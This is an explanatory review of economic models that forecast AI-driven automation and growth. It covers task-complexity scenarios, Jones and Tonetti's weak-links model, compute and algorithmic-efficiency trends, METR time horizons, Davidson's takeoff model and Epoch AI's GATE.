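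Suppose the index doubles every year. In about ten years, machines will be able to do a task 1,000 times as complex as the hardest one they can do today, and in about twenty years, a task a million times as complex. Full automation therefore takes about ten years if the hardest human task is 1,000 times as complex, but it never happens if there is always a more complex task that people can do.

Korinek and Suh compare the two arrival times in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, 5 and 20 years, with a "business as usual" scenario in which AI automates tasks gradually, as machines have in past decades. Wages can keep rising while people still have complex tasks to do, as long as automation does not outpace capital accumulation. Once machines can do every task, output grows as fast as the economy can add machines, and wages collapse because people compete with increasingly plentiful machines.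 Korinek also expects scarce resources such as land, raw materials and perhaps energy to become relatively more valuable, since their supply can't be expanded like that of computers and robots.

The growth of compute is some evidence for an index that rises exponentially, but we cannot infer from it how complex the hardest human tasks are. In the example above, misjudging that complexity by a factor of 1,000 moves the date of full automation by ten years. Korinek and Suh therefore try different dates. Their work shows what would happen if AGI arrived in 5 or 20 years, but not which is more likely.

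### Projecting automation from its own past

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and co-author of the September scenarios, and Christopher Tonetti start from history. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that have been essential to US industries for decades and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people therefore shrank by about 1.7 percent a year.

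In this model a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The benefit comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. They also calculate that the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023 if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, with machines and people still improving at their actual rates.

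This result counts against forecasts that hold the list of automatable tasks fixed, although the loss over ten years would be much smaller than over seventy-three. The result also depends on data that Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, the machines' 3.6-point advantage falls to 0.1 points.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti give automation an important role in their account of the past, but they project only a slow acceleration in growth. They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, lower than the 0.5 in the September scenarios. As a result, the tasks that machines do badly, which they call weak links, limit total output however well machines do the others.

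They work out how much this matters by supposing that machines become infinitely productive at some set of tasks while everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>.

Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by just under 20 percent if σ is 0.3 and by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. The case for slow growth therefore depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti infer a low value from evidence on how easily firms substitute capital for labour, while the estimates that Korinek and colleagues cite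 range from below 1 to above 1.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) supports this with the history of computing. A phone has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer did in the early 1970s, but information technology still accounts for less than 5 percent of US value added because its prices fell so quickly. Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

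To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Automation is therefore endogenous in their model, even though compute plays no separate role. They run the model with two rates of improvement.

If machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. It makes almost no difference for 75 years whether a few tasks always require people. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that case, incomes in the model become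 infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary, and its numbers have changed. In an earlier version, the gain by 2060 was 19 percent. In the slides that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the faster case reaches 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, gives 2040 as the date for that figure.

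### Does the model ignore recent progress in AI?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti's model is not specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its components ten years ago. They fit the model to decades of data, so what researchers have learned about AI in the past three to five years does not affect the result. Coey was writing about the earlier version, in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040.

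Coey also identifies forces missing from the model that could speed up growth. Companies have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that hold them back, but in the model new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion. The model also does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. AI might also make research more productive, which would change parameters that Jones and Tonetti estimated from past data. Coey suggests adding "digital workers", a stock of AI labour that grows with investment in AI, though he concedes that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

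The best reply is that weak links slow growth even when machines improve very quickly. The version of the paper dated 18 days after Coey's post includes the computer-industry case, and growth in that case still doesn't approach 10 percent until 2040. At an elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. Faster progress at tasks AI already does well therefore cannot overturn the conclusion by itself. Adding digital workers might not overturn it either, because capital in the model can already replace people completely at any task it can do. Digital workers would matter mainly if they multiplied faster than other capital or could take over the weak links.

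This reply addresses the size of the effect better than it addresses the lack of evidence about AI. The rate for the computer case is based on the history of one industry and uses no measurements of recent AI systems. The simulation also starts at 4.2 percent growth, about twice the long-run average, so it does not show how an economy would get from today's growth rate to a much higher one.

Bayesian Investor accepts the logic of weak links but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post predicts that robots will match typical human workers at general labour by around 2030, and reads the slower of Jones's cases as implying the 2040s or later. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks no longer involve human labour. It cites as evidence that AI systems can complete ever longer tasks on a computer, and asserts that physical work will follow the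 same pattern. That is a guess about capability, and the model cannot test it because the arrival date of such robots would have to be assumed.

### What a chosen path gains and loses

With a chosen path, people can see exactly where they disagree. Someone might accept the substantial scenario but expect firms to use AI on only 20 percent of the relevant occasions. The TFP gain then falls from 3.2 to 1.6 percent, entirely because of one number that researchers can eventually check with surveys. Anthropic's online tool lets people without training in economics make the same kind of comparison.

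This flexibility also allows implausible combinations. A user can assume that AI doubles productivity but is used very little, although firms would presumably adopt such a tool quickly. The September model doesn't connect its inputs, so a fall in AI investment would not change the path of capability. Jones and Tonetti only partly avoid this last problem. In their model, research spending speeds up automation, but a billion dollars spent on AI research has the same effect as a billion spent on any other research.

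The hardest problem is choosing among the scenarios. Korinek and colleagues expect future data to show which one is closest to reality, but the scenarios all start from the same observed use of AI in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Past automation is a guide only if AI resembles earlier machines. The median answers in their survey of US adults are close to the substantial scenario, but most respondents have no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve. A forecaster who needs a number before 2028 therefore needs other evidence about the speed of progress, and trends in compute are one candidate.

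## How is capability growth derived from compute?

Compute-centric modellers estimate how fast effective compute is growing, then convert it into performance using a formula fitted to existing AI models. Some parts of this calculation have much better evidence than others. Researchers can count chips and look up their prices, but few developers publish how much compute went into their latest models, and the error ranges for the yearly gain from better algorithms run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

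### Spending, chips and algorithms

Effective compute grows because developers spend more, each dollar buys more operations, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. These growth rates multiply. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and compute per dollar about 1.5-fold. Raw compute has therefore grown 3.75-fold, or about 4 times a year. They also estimate that developers need about a third as much compute each year to reach the same result. Effective compute then grows by

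2.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 11.25

times a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 as a conservative estimate.

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute 45 percent of this growth, spending 38 percent and hardware 17 percent. Small errors in the yearly rates compound quickly. At 10 times a year, effective compute grows 100,000-fold in five years. If the other rates stay the same, five-year growth is about 24,000-fold if algorithms improve only 2-fold a year, and about 74 million-fold if they improve 10-fold a year.

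Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports somewhat faster growth in raw compute. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute. Performance per dollar showed almost no improvement until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

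Training runs have recently grown faster than the supply of chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the largest runs can keep growing fivefold a year only if they last longer or use a rising share of the world's chips. That growth may already have weakened. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, says that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

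### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency also count gains from better training data. Researchers have tried several ways of measuring it.

A simple method is to pick a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that amount falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Other papers fit a statistical model relating performance to compute and date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice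 exam.

A third approach uses model families, in which a developer trains several sizes of model with the same methods. Differences within a family show the effect of compute, and researchers attribute the rest of the improvement over time to algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) both use this approach. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead starts from the falling prices that developers charge for running models, and removes the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

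| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Models from 2012 to 2023, initial training only |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Many benchmarks, three model families |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | Length of tasks that AI can complete |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5-fold (7.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2024) | | One benchmark, gains shared by all developers |
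| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | | Prices for running models, 2024 to 2025 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | | Cheapest model at each capability level |

Anson Ho, lead author on two of these studies, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year in Epoch AI's February article, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He adds that his answer could change from day to day.

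The highest numbers measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. In a single dataset, Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold. But the compute of the smallest model to reach 15 percent on the exam, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Some small models learn from the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation, and researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute, but building it required the original.

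Catch-up progress still matters to economists because it lowers the price of work that AI can already do. But the slower estimates are more relevant for predicting when AI will be able to do new work.

Much of the gain may also come from better data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge points to Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data to AI developers and each have revenue of about $1 billion. Developers now use filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the skills they want, instead of raw web pages. If Millidge is right, future gains depend partly on how much more useful data developers can buy or generate, which a single efficiency multiplier leaves out.

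### Scaling laws for loss

The first widely used formulas relating compute to performance predict a model's loss. During its initial training (pre-training), a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

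In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided that the developer chooses the model's size well. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that separates the number of parameters *N* from the number of training tokens *D*:

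*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

The 1.69 is loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer must divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. Kaplan's team recommended spending most of any increase in compute on larger models, but Hoffmann's team found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

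Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies their formula to Chinchilla and to larger models, with parameters and data growing by the same factor.

| Training compute | Removable loss | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations) | 0.247 | 1.937 | 14.4% |
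| 10 times as much | 0.175 | 1.865 | 15.5% |
| 100 times | 0.124 | 1.814 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 times | 0.088 | 1.778 | 16.9% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 29 percent of the remaining removable loss. If Chinchilla's compute cost $1 million, the first such reduction would cost an extra $9 million, the second $90 million and the third $900 million, at constant prices. Developers therefore have to keep multiplying compute to make steady progress, and progress would slow if they only added the same amount each year.

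Loss is of little direct use to an economist. In the last column, a thousand times the compute raises the typical probability of the right token from 14 to 17 percent, and one cannot tell from the formula whether the better model can prepare a tax return.

### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on methods that these formulas do not cover. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems such as mathematical proofs or programming tasks, and training makes the approaches that earn high scores more likely. Developers also let models use more compute at run time by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training, although larger pre-training runs still help. According to Epoch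 AI, the first models trained to reason in this way needed roughly a tenth as much training compute to reach a given score on some science and mathematics tests.

Economists have little published evidence for deriving capability growth from compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. They also found no data on how much AI companies spend on run-time compute for research, though they quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months. Anthropic has estimated that methods used after pre-training raise efficiency 3-fold a year, but it called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it.

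A modeller can add reinforcement learning to total training compute, but this assumes that an operation used for it adds as much capability as one used for predicting text. Longer reasoning at run time also makes each use of a model more expensive, so an AI system might be able to do a job long before it can do so for less than a person's wage.

The world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) is growing faster than raw compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

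### Test scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

For a measure closer to useful ability, researchers relate compute to scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Mertens and colleagues find that ten times the training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 2.2 (an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds). A model that scores 50 percent would rise to 69 percent with ten times the compute, 83 percent with a hundred times and 91 percent with a thousand times. The gains shrink because scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so a single benchmark stops being informative once the best models approach that limit.

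Ho and colleagues get around this by putting 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model with capability *C* achieves a score of

σ(α(*C* − *D*))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*. Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Older models have scores on easy tests and newer ones on hard tests, but enough models have taken both for a computer to estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and no information about dates or compute.

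Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2026, its *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the top score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year.

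Cunningham and colleagues use a conversion rate from earlier Epoch AI studies, in which the index rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold, or 15 points for every tenfold increase. At the DeepMind team's rate of tenfold growth a year, the index should gain 15 points a year, very close to the actual 14. But the agreement may be a coincidence. By the same conversion, fivefold annual growth in training compute alone would add more than 10 points a year, yet models without reasoning training gained only 6. Since the conversion greatly overestimates their gains, it is risky to assume that it will hold for the next generation of methods.

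The index also reduces many abilities to one number. GPT-6 Astra leads overall and scores 170 on mathematics, but it scores 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, that scores depend on how much run-time compute the tester allows, and that the scale ignores speed and price. An index point has no natural economic meaning.

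### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI agents attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

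In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR changed a modelling assumption, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's horizon at 80 percent success.

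METR later measured time horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. But it says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can locate the 50 percent point only if its set includes enough long tasks that the agent fails. When an agent completes nearly every task, the results give only a lower limit on its time horizon, so the trend for the most capable models of 2026 is uncertain.

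A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most paid work. In February 2026, when the best 50 percent horizons were several hours, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

Whitfill and colleagues connect the horizon to compute by comparing models of different sizes from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They find that a 1 percent increase in training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.454 percent. At that rate, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and neither family is among today's leading models.

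With this figure, a horizon that doubles every seven months requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year, which roughly agrees with the DeepMind calculation. A doubling time of four months requires growth of nearly 100-fold a year. If raw compute grows 5-fold a year, algorithmic improvements would have to contribute another 20-fold, twice Anson Ho's best guess. More likely, reinforcement learning and run-time compute lengthen the horizon in ways that comparisons between older models don't capture.

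### Why the trend does not isolate compute

Capability has risen steadily with compute, but its other likely causes have grown at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown 2- to 3-fold a year, the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. Spending on data has also risen.

When several causes grow together at steady rates, data over time can't show how much each contributes. Suppose the index gains 14 points a year while compute and algorithms both improve. The data fit equally well whether compute adds 12 points and algorithms 2, or compute adds 2 and algorithms 12. Both splits also give the same forecast as long as both trends continue. But if compute stops growing and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the index gains 2 points a year under the first split and 12 under the second.

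Ho and colleagues try to solve this problem by comparing model families, since models in one family share the same algorithms. On their original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. They estimate that algorithms alone would have added 0.3 units a year, a little over half, but the range across the three Llama families is 0.1 to 0.5. So algorithms could account for anything from under a fifth to about nine-tenths of the progress.

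Mertens and colleagues reach a more confident answer by separating the effect of compute from those of release date and lasting differences between developers. At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. This conclusion rests partly on an estimate that looks doubtful, which is that training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of their last, GPT-4.5. Meta trained the Llama model on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup>. That is eight times the largest training run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, and if the estimate were smaller, compute would explain less of the improvement.

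Their results are also evidence against using a single number for the quality of algorithms at each date. Even among models from the same developer, and after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile get 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. Anson Ho and colleagues assumed in 2024 that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill has objected that this assumption could make algorithmic progress look much faster or slower than it was, and Ho has since called the criticism potentially devastating.

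Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one thing at a time. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Their benefits also overlapped, so combining them gave a 7.9-fold improvement rather than the 21.7-fold improvement obtained by multiplying the individual gains.

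The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design for processing text, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. This gain grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute of 2023 and account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that total comes from the Transformer and from the better balance of parameters and data that Hoffmann's team recommended.

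If this is right, much of what researchers record as algorithmic progress comes from using more compute with a few good designs. The factors in the DeepMind calculation would then be linked, so slower growth in compute would also reduce the 3-fold gain from algorithms. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments used at most about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, while the conclusion concerns models that used 100,000 times as many. The experiments also did not test better data or reinforcement learning.

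Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers discover better algorithms through experiments that need compute. This is plausible, since by one estimate only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, because algorithmic progress slows too. If researchers' labour also contributes and keeps growing at its past rate, growth of the time horizon falls by about 45 percent. But these results rest on the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experiments, which the historical trend cannot confirm.

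Better evidence would have to come from the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

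## How do compute-centric models turn capability into economic growth?

The best-known compute-centric growth models are built on an assumed direct relationship between effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do, and don't use test scores or time horizons. As AI does more tasks, the extra output pays for more compute. Davidson (2023) developed this approach for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code for his model and ran the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Two years later, Epoch AI published GATE, which has a similar core.

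### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that using AI would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

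Davidson starts by estimating how much compute it would have taken, using 2020 methods, to train AI that can do every cognitive task. His median estimate, as Epoch AI reports it, is 10<sup>36</sup> operations. That is about a trillion times the computation a human brain does in its first 30 years, by another estimate Epoch AI cites. Davidson then guesses that AI that can do only 20 percent of these tasks would need a ten-thousandth as much compute. He calls this difference the effective FLOP gap (FLOP stands for floating-point operations), and considers anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible.

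The time needed to cross the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. In Davidson's simplest calculation, the largest training run grows fivefold a year at first, partly because developers devote a rising share of the world's chips to it. Growth slows to 2.5-fold a year when they can't raise that share further. The average is about 3.2-fold a year, so crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years.

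His full model treats the limits on investment more carefully, which lengthens the crossing to 12 years. He then lets AI do part of the work in chip design, AI research and the rest of the economy. This feedback, which nobody has yet observed at that scale, speeds up research and raises the output available for training runs, shortening the crossing to 5 years. When he draws the uncertain inputs at random many times, the median falls to about 3 years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5.

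If AI needs less compute than expected to do every task, it would also go from doing 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent faster. The gap in compute requirements between those two points can't be as large. Developers would also reach 20 percent while a single training run still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could close much of the gap just by raising that share.

The simulations leave out shortages of data and delays in deploying AI. Davidson uses his judgement to adjust for such omissions, which leaves his median at 3 years but widens the range, with a 10 percent chance of more than 20 years. His model also projects GDP, but he defines takeoff by what AI could do, because capability might grow explosively while bottlenecks delay its effect on GDP.

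### From investment to effective compute

GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Epoch AI built it in three modules, and the first converts money into effective compute.

Investors can buy computing hardware or pay for research that improves hardware or software. If *S* is the number of effective operations obtained from each physical one, set to 1 in 2025, and *R* is annual spending on software research in dollars, then software efficiency grows each year by

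0.0307 × *S*<sup>−0.32</sup> × *R*<sup>0.14</sup>.

With the default spending of $5 billion, this gives a growth rate of 70 percent. Doubling the budget raises the rate by only about a tenth, to 77 percent. Each doubling of efficiency lowers the rate by a fifth because further improvements are harder to find. Hardware growth follows the same kind of rule, starting at 27.5 percent a year.

Growth in hardware and software efficiency slows further as each approaches an assumed physical limit. Epoch AI puts the limit for hardware at 100,000 times its present efficiency. For software, the paper lists 10,000 times among its default values but 100,000 times in its explanation of them. The evidence on returns to research is limited. Epoch AI bases its estimate loosely on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of its development.

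The stock of effective compute, *C*, then changes at the rate

d*C*/d*t* = *C* × (growth rate of *S*) − 0.3 × *C* + *I* × *H* × *S*,

where *I* is spending on new hardware at normal prices and *H* is the number of operations a year that a dollar buys. The first term is the gain from better software, which makes every existing chip more useful. The second is the loss of 30 percent of the hardware each year to breakdowns and obsolescence. Better hardware appears only in the last term, because it improves new chips and leaves old ones as they were. At the starting rates, effective compute would grow by 40 percent a year even if nobody bought another chip.

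Buying chips quickly is expensive, since new factories take about two years to start production. If buyers add a fraction *g* to the world's stock in a year, the default settings multiply the normal price by

((1 + 2*g*)<sup>4</sup> − 1) / (8*g*).

In GATE, expanding the stock of chips by 10 percent raises the price per chip to about a third above normal. A 50 percent expansion raises it to 3.75 times normal, and doubling the stock raises it to ten times normal. For very large orders, buying twice as many chips costs about 16 times as much in total. GATE also caps the world's physical compute at 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations a year because computers give off heat.

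### From effective compute to automated tasks

In the second module, Epoch AI ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest to automate. Unlike Davidson's cognitive tasks, these include physical work. Machines can do 10 percent of the tasks at the start, and this share stays constant until effective compute reaches a lower threshold. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until AI can do every task.

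By default, full automation requires 10<sup>36.5</sup> operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, leaving a gap of 10.8 powers of ten. It assumes that automation happens over the last 55 percent of that gap, or 5.9 powers of ten, starting at about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> operations. Within that range, every tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI take over another 15 percent of tasks.

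This relationship has the least evidence of any in GATE. The upper threshold comes from a 2020 study by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by analogy with the human brain and evolution. Epoch AI allows values from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>. It says it has only weak evidence for the width of the gap, which it chose partly by guessing how much automation another decade of scaling would bring.

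How much the threshold matters depends on how fast effective compute grows. The table shows how long the largest training run would take to grow from its 2025 size to each of three possible thresholds, at constant growth rates.

| Operations needed for full automation | Growing tenfold a year | Growing about threefold a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>33</sup> | 7 years | 15 years | 24 years |
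| 10<sup>36.5</sup> | 11 years | 22 years | 36 years |
| 10<sup>41</sup> | 15 years | 31 years | 51 years |

If compute grows tenfold a year, which is close to recent estimates, each extra factor of ten in the compute required for full automation delays it by one year. The delay is two years at Davidson's long-run average growth of half a power of ten per year, and 3.3 years if compute only doubles annually. A 1,000-fold error in the estimated requirement therefore moves the date by three years at the fastest of these rates and ten at the slowest. Economists who expect compute growth to slow thus have more reason to care how much compute full automation requires.

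### Training once and running many copies

Some effective compute goes to training, which extends the range of tasks AI can do, and the rest runs the trained models. Epoch AI measures AI labour in "digital workers", each able to do as much of a task as one person. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute one digital worker needs.

A digital worker doing the easiest task needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a year, based on early software for reading printed characters. The hardest task takes 10<sup>24</sup>, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power, adjusted for the brain's efficiency. The 10<sup>28</sup> operations available for running AI in 2025 would support 10 trillion digital workers at the easiest task but only 10,000 at the hardest, if AI could already do it. A dollar of hardware in 2025 provides 10<sup>18</sup> operations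 a year, so each worker at the hardest task would need chips worth $1 million. Better hardware and software reduce that cost later.

Developers can partly replace training with extra computation at run time, such as by having an AI system produce many answers and pick the best. In GATE, a system with a tenth of the training a task requires can still do the task with 100 times the normal running compute. Epoch AI caps running compute at 100,000 times the normal amount, which makes up for about a 300-fold shortfall in training. Full automation would therefore be technically possible with a training run of 10<sup>34</sup> operations. But one digital worker doing the hardest task would then use 10<sup>29</sup> operations a year, ten times the world's total for running AI in 2025, so it would rarely be worth the cost.

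The same trade-off can produce increasing returns to scale, as Epoch AI shows in a separate derivation. Twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so output is proportional to running compute, *I*. More training, *T*, makes each copy more efficient. If ten times the training reduces the running compute needed for the same output by a factor of 10<sup>*c*</sup>, then

output = constant × *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>.

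Epoch AI thinks *c* is around 1, but is very uncertain. If *c* is 1, a company that doubles both its training compute and its running compute gets four times the output, because it trains a model once and every copy benefits. A law firm that doubles its staff can't get the same gain, because each new lawyer has to go through law school separately.

Epoch AI describes a hypothetical economy in which AI uses chips to make more chips, with half of the chips training models and half running them. More chips allow more training, which makes each chip more productive, so the growth rate keeps rising. With *c* equal to 1 and both the number of chips and accumulated training compute starting at 1, the equations give an infinite number of chips after about 3.1 units of time.

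That result shows how strong the feedback is and why it must eventually fail. Developers can typically trade training compute for running compute over only a few powers of ten, and no amount of training could let a model write a word with less than one operation. Epoch AI also leaves out falling prices, although the price of a service would normally drop if AI supplied four times as much of it. GATE is more restrictive because, once a model has enough training for a task, more training doesn't reduce the compute needed to do it. The gains therefore come only from tasks near the limit of the model's abilities and from tasks it couldn't do before.

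### From automated tasks to output

The third module is a standard growth model. Epoch AI assumes that output is

*Y* = *A* × *N*<sup>0.65</sup> × *K*<sup>0.35</sup>,

where *K* is capital other than computers and *N* combines the work of people and digital workers across all tasks. Productivity, *A*, stays constant. AI does not help to invent better medicines or engines, for example, and it affects output only by adding labour. Leaving out these discoveries makes GATE's growth rates lower than they would otherwise be.

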